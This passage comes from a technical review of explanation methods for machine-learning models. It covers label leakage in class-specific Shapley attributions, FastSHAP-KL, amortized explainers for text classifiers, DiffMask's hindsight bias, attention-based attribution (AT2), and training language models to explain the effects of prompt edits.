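Jethani and colleagues use an input with two features to prove that such leakage is possible. Feature 1 is a random number between 0 and 1, feature 2 is always 0.5, and the probability that the label is 1 is the average of the two. The explanation may show only one feature. If feature 1 is 0.2, the complete input gives label 1 a probability of 0.35 and label 0 a probability of 0.65.

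Suppose the explainer knows the label. When the label is 0, it shows feature 1, and the evaluator gives the correct label a probability of 0.65. When the label is 1, it shows feature 2, which carries no information, and the evaluator gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. The two probabilities add up to 1.15, which is possible only because the explainer chooses which feature to show based on the label. The log-probability of the correct label, averaged over all inputs, is −0.55 with one feature visible and −0.65 with both.

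Jethani and colleagues tested for leakage on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. They requested explanations for the correct label and measured the evaluator's log-probability for that label as they gave it more of the top-ranked features. On all three data sets, many of the seven class-specific methods produced a higher log-probability with part of the input than with all of it.

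Evaluator errors could produce the same pattern, for example if the evaluator handled short inputs better than complete ones. To check this, Jethani and colleagues used two methods that don't receive the class and so can't leak the label on average. In two cases these methods also scored slightly higher than the complete input, which must be due to evaluator error. The class-specific methods scored higher still, so leakage probably explains most of their gain over the complete input.

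In the Imagenette and CIFAR-10 tests, FastSHAP explained the predicted class, which avoids leaking the correct label. But the inclusion score counts how often the evaluator predicts that same class, so an explanation can score higher by hiding evidence for other classes. The same was true for every method compared, so the ranking may be fair. The inclusion scores could still overstate how well the top patches represent the full prediction.

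An explanation that highlights only the evidence for a model's prediction can give its reader false confidence. Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. If a model gives the patient a 52% risk of death and the highlights support only that prediction, the clinician may miss evidence that the patient will survive. Looking at the attributions for every class would help, but many users can't spare the effort.

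### Explaining all the class probabilities together

FastSHAP-KL, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, uses this value function:

$$v(S)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(x)\,\Vert\,g(x_S)\big)$$

Here g(x) gives the surrogate's class probabilities for the complete input, and g(x_S) gives them when only the features in S are visible. A feature gets credit for bringing the probabilities closer to those for the complete input, whichever class it supports.

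When "denies" is the last word restored to the hospital note, FastSHAP's value for readmission falls from 0.80 to 0.55, which lowers the word's attribution. The new value rises from −0.16 to 0, which raises the attribution and makes "denies" more likely to appear in an explanation that shows the most important words first.

FastSHAP-KL uses FastSHAP's loss but produces one attribution per input instead of one per class. SHAP-KL computes the same Shapley values separately for each input. The table shows the average log-probability of the correct label as more features become visible. Class-specific methods explain the predicted class. Scores closer to zero are better.

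| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |

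FastSHAP-KL does better than FastSHAP on the heart recordings and much better on the retinal photographs. Its score on the photographs corresponds to a typical probability of about 25% for the correct label, compared with 16% for FastSHAP. FastSHAP does slightly better on the discharge notes, but the choice of method hardly matters there because all the methods tested have typical probabilities between 53% and 54%.

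The retinal results also show that FastSHAP can do badly even when the evaluator resembles its surrogate. LIME still beats it there, despite relying on unfamiliar masked inputs. So does KernelSHAP with the surrogate, which estimates the same values as FastSHAP but without a trained explainer. FastSHAP's network may have learned those values poorly. Amortization alone can't be the cause, because FastSHAP-KL beats SHAP-KL on the same photographs. A single attribution per input may be easier to learn than a separate one for each class.

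Grad-CAM's ranking again varies by dataset. On the heart recordings it scores almost as well as REAL-X, the best method there, but it scores worst on the retinal photographs. REAL-X is also inconsistent, and Jethani and colleagues could not train it successfully on the discharge notes with any of five settings.

The measure favors the new methods. Jethani and colleagues prove that, for an explainer without access to the correct label, the best ranking keeps the class probabilities as close as possible to those for the complete input. FastSHAP-KL is trained on nearly the same objective, but it averages over all subsets instead of only those that appear as features are revealed in ranked order. This difference may explain why it can score below class-specific methods despite the proof.

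A single ranking can't always give the best set of features at every size. Suppose features 1 and 2 determine the label together but reveal little separately, while feature 3 nearly determines it alone. The best single feature is 3, but the best pair is 1 and 2, so a ranking that starts with feature 3 can't have the best pair as its top two. An inclusion score averages over sizes, so the method with the best average may not choose the best patches or words for the amount a user wants to see.

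Class-specific attributions are still useful when the question is about the same class for every input. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist may want to know which parts of each molecule raise the predicted probability that it stops growth, even if other parts lower it. Jethani and colleagues leave open how best to evaluate such explanations.

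## Do learned explainers work for language models?

Hiding a patch of a photograph leaves every other pixel in place. Text has no equally simple operation, because words depend on their neighbours for grammar and on their order for meaning. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "The plot is not superb". Researchers can hide a word, or a longer stretch of text, in several ways:

- Dropping a token shortens the text and moves every later token forward. Without "plot", the sentence is ungrammatical. Without "not", it is grammatical but means the opposite.
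- Replacing a token with a mask token keeps the length and the positions, but interrupts the sentence with a symbol that ordinary text doesn't contain.
- Blocking attention to a token stops the rest of the text from drawing on it. The other tokens keep their positions, and nothing fills the gap.
- Removing a whole sentence or passage usually keeps the grammar intact, but it can shorten the input a lot and leave a later "she" or "it" with nothing to refer to.

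ViT Shapley hides image patches by blocking attention to them. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) applies the same operation to text and estimates the effect of removing each token without training an explainer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but allows any token in the vocabulary to fill it, which resembles the conditional value.

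*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that Shapley values assume the same input always gives the same output, but models that generate text usually choose their words partly at random. Researchers can get round this by tracking the probability of one fixed response, or by sampling many responses and counting how often a behaviour occurs.

### Shapley values that change with the random seed

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained BERT classifiers on two tasks, labeling restaurant reviews as positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They hid words by replacing them with the padding token, which normally fills the unused space after a short text.

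Yang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP five times on the same 500 texts from each task, changing only the random seed. With 200 samples per review, the rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.16, and the runs shared about one of their top five tokens. Rankings were less stable for longer texts. They explain that a single word or short phrase can decide the label, and a random sample is less likely to test it in a longer text.

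Permutation sampling with 25 random orders was much more stable, but it took three minutes per review because each order adds the tokens one at a time. Yang and colleagues used its scores to train a replacement, a BERT network with one extra layer that outputs a score for each token. The network learned by regression, with a squared-error loss, from scores for 25,000 reviews and 9,815 sentence pairs.

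The table compares the methods by rank correlation. For the network, the second column compares copies that differ only in their random training seed. The last two columns measure agreement with permutation sampling.

| Method | Seconds per review | Between runs, reviews | Agreement, reviews | Agreement, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 33 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
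| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 123 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 184 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| FastSHAP | – | – | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Trained network | under 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The network is up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples and agrees better with the reference on both tasks. With 2,000 samples, KernelSHAP still agrees less well than the network on reviews, but much better on MNLI. The FastSHAP result is probably not a fair test of FastSHAP's loss, because memory limits forced Yang and colleagues to use small batches and only 32 subsets per text.

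The network performed well with about 5,000 training reviews. Computing their scores takes about 255 hours on one graphics card, at 184 seconds per review. Ignoring the time to train the network itself, using it makes up those hours after about 5,000 further reviews compared with permutation sampling, but only after about 270,000 compared with KernelSHAP at 200 samples.

A trained explainer always gives the same scores for the same text, but some randomness remains between trained copies, and someone who uses only one copy won't see it. Scores from two copies trained on the same reviews have a correlation of 0.76, while scores from copies trained on different random tenths of the data have a correlation of only 0.40.

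Permutation sampling can also start from the network's scores. On reviews, adding two random orders to the network's scores gave an agreement of 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone. With five orders, the advantage was smaller (0.71 compared with 0.69).

Yang and colleagues tested the explainer on new data by applying it and the restaurant-review classifier to film reviews. The explainer's agreement with permutation sampling fell to about 0.50, slightly above the 0.46 that KernelSHAP reached with 100 samples. The explainer took 0.017 seconds per review, compared with 1.6 seconds for KernelSHAP.

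Two further tests did not use the reference scores. In one, Yang and colleagues masked up to 20% of the tokens, most important first, and measured the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with the network's ranking than with KernelSHAP's at 200 samples, but more slowly than with KernelSHAP's at 2,000. On reviews, the network had agreed better with the reference scores than 2,000-sample KernelSHAP did, so it may rank the text as a whole quite well but be worse at finding the few words that matter most. Like the training scores, this test relies on the classifier's response to masked text, and it has no evaluator model to check that response.

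In the other test, a second model used the explanation scores to help adapt the MNLI classifier to recognising paraphrases. Accuracy was 68.0% with the network's scores, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's and 67.3% when every token had the same score. The explanations barely helped, so this test gives little evidence about which method is better.

### DiffMask and the problem of hindsight

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, take the search approach. Their method, DiffMask, predicts which tokens a model could lose without changing its output. It works as follows:

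1. Run the target model on the complete text and save its hidden states, the values it computes for each token at each layer.
2. At each layer up to a chosen depth, a small network reads the hidden states so far and votes to keep or drop each token. A single vote to drop is enough.
3. Replace every dropped token with a learned vector b, which is the same for all texts and positions.
4. Run the target model again and compare the two outputs.

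Training solves

$$\min\ \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i\neq 0]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(\hat x)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here zᵢ is the mask value for token i, x̂ is the masked text, and D measures the difference between the outputs. The sum counts the tokens kept, and ε is the largest difference allowed. In practice, an adjustable penalty replaces the strict limit. During training, the mask values are random numbers. A value can be exactly 0, which removes the token completely, but gradients can still reach the small networks. A token's attribution is the probability that its mask value is not 0.

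De Cao and colleagues argue that searching for a mask separately on each text gives misleading answers. In their example, a model reads a row of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "yes", so the search drops everything else. But the model is right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because the search had to remove the other digits and check the output to determine that they were dispensable.

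It also occurs on real text. Given a passage about two American football teams and a question about where the Broncos practised, an exact search kept almost nothing but the answer, dropping even the question. The model still answered correctly when the passage contained nothing else to choose, but it may still have used the question when it read the whole passage.

DiffMask's small networks predict a mask before anyone tests it. At the lowest layer, a digit's hidden state contains nothing about the question, so the networks keep every digit. One layer later, the model has combined each digit with the question, and the networks keep only the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues worked out that the correct attribution for this layer gives equal credit to every 8 and 1. DiffMask's average divergence from that attribution was 0.00, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for the other methods they measured.

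Fitting DiffMask's masks to each text separately, with no shared network, gave results similar to those of the search. This supports the argument that amortization limits hindsight, although the evidence on the question-answering task consists of examples.

However, the protection seems to come from limiting what the explainer can read, not just from sharing its weights across texts. An explainer that could read the final layer, where the model's "yes" is already encoded, could learn to keep one 8 every time. De Cao and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier trained explainer that reads later layers. By the same reasoning, an explainer with its own large encoder, such as AHA's, could compute the answer first and then choose a mask to fit it.

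When DiffMask masked 46% of a BERT sentiment classifier's input tokens, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 37.9% to 38.3%. This confirms that training met its objective, but it is weaker evidence than the toy task, where the correct answer doesn't depend on masking. The classifier had never seen the vector b that replaced the masked tokens, and DiffMask had chosen b to preserve the output. De Cao and colleagues also found that strongly positive and negative words stayed unmasked through more layers than neutral ones, which makes the explanations plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful.

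### Predicting ablations from attention

Large language models make repeated ablation (removing parts of the input and measuring the effect) more expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced a method called AT2 that needs very little training. It uses the weights that the model's attention heads already assign to earlier tokens. The score of a token or sentence s is

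$$\tau_s=\sum_h\theta_h\,A_h(s)$$

where A_h(s) is the attention that head h pays to s, averaged over the response. The coefficient θ_h, which is the same for all texts, represents how well that head's attention predicts the effect of removing something. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the explainer has only 1,024 numbers to learn.

The training signal comes from 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each. Every ablation blocks attention to about half the tokens, and the probability of the original response is measured. Training adjusts the coefficients so that the total score of the visible tokens correlates with the log-odds of that response.

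In the main held-out test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on general instructions and tested it on news summaries and three kinds of question answering. It performed about as well as a version trained on the task being tested, and about as well as a separate linear model fitted to many ablations of each text. It also consistently outperformed gradients and a plain average of the attention weights. Coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

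AT2 produces an explanation in less than half the time of one forward pass, while a separate linear model needs at least 32 passes for similar quality. The ablations used to train AT2 take 64,000 passes, so it uses less total compute than the linear model only after about 2,000 explanations.

Both main scores are ablation tests. One measures how well the attributions predict the effects of random ablations like those in training. The other removes the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences. This is harder for long texts because training always removed about half the tokens at once.

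To test whether the scores were useful, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used them to select passages on HotpotQA, where each question comes with two relevant passages and several distractors. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model to answer again. The answers improved, and they improved more than when the scores came from 32 fresh ablations. This shows that AT2 can find relevant passages, but it is less clear evidence of faithfulness. If a distractor had misled the model, a faithful attribution would rank it highly, and keeping it would not help correct the answer.

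AT2 has an advantage over explainers with a large pretrained encoder because its thousand coefficients can't store much knowledge of what evidence usually looks like. Its scores therefore have to come mostly from the target model's attention.

*SelfCite* (2025) uses ablation as a reward instead. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model to cite the parts of its context whose removal changes the probability of its statement. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also learns masks from the effects of interventions, but its masks cover a model's internal components and weights instead of its input text.

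### Explanations in words

A language model can also learn to describe, in a sentence, the effect of an ablation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and ran Qwen3-8B with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict, from the question with the hint, whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

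On held-out questions, the trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model, which rarely predicted any change. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 58.1%. Li and colleagues take the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But the test used the same kind of hint and the same ablation as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model could explain the influence of anything else.

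In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the model's behaviour changes. Training a model to explain itself also shifts its answers slightly, so the training labels go out of date. They used a penalty to keep the answers close to the original ones. When the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

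Here the explainer and the target share weights, so a change in behaviour can carry over to the explanations. AHA's explainer, by contrast, kept describing the old classifier after an update. Guo and colleagues tested this by copying hidden states from one question to another, leaving the hint in place. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

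*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that researchers can't compute labels once and reuse them, because the correct explanation depends on the model's current decisions. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that old labels can work if most of them remain correct. When they deliberately made 40% or more of the labels wrong, the explanations collapsed. They caution that each of their models learned about only one type of cue.

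*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trains on a much wider range of causes. In its pipeline, CHIVE, an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts, edits the prompts and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small program's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Such edits can leave an ordinary prompt, which avoids much of the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

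The training task is to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifts the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, then tested them on new investigations, on prompts from an automated red-teaming tool and on planted hints, which they had left out of training. Both models improved substantially on all three.

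This evaluation is broader than the held-out tests of Li and colleagues, but it is still a test of predicted edits. It also excludes both edits with intermediate effects and behaviours that varied for no clear reason, so the results don't cover the hardest cases.

On the new investigations, the trained models only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same conversation but wasn't trained on the target. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own, so they found no sign of the privileged access that Li and colleagues reported. The two studies used different tasks, and a model may have an advantage in explaining hints that doesn't extend to more varied behaviour.

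Results from planted hints can be too optimistic. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in free text instead of answering yes or no. They scored the explanations by giving them to other models and checking whether those models predicted the effects of edits better. This helped weak models but misled strong ones, because the explanations' claims about edits were confident and specific but often wrong.
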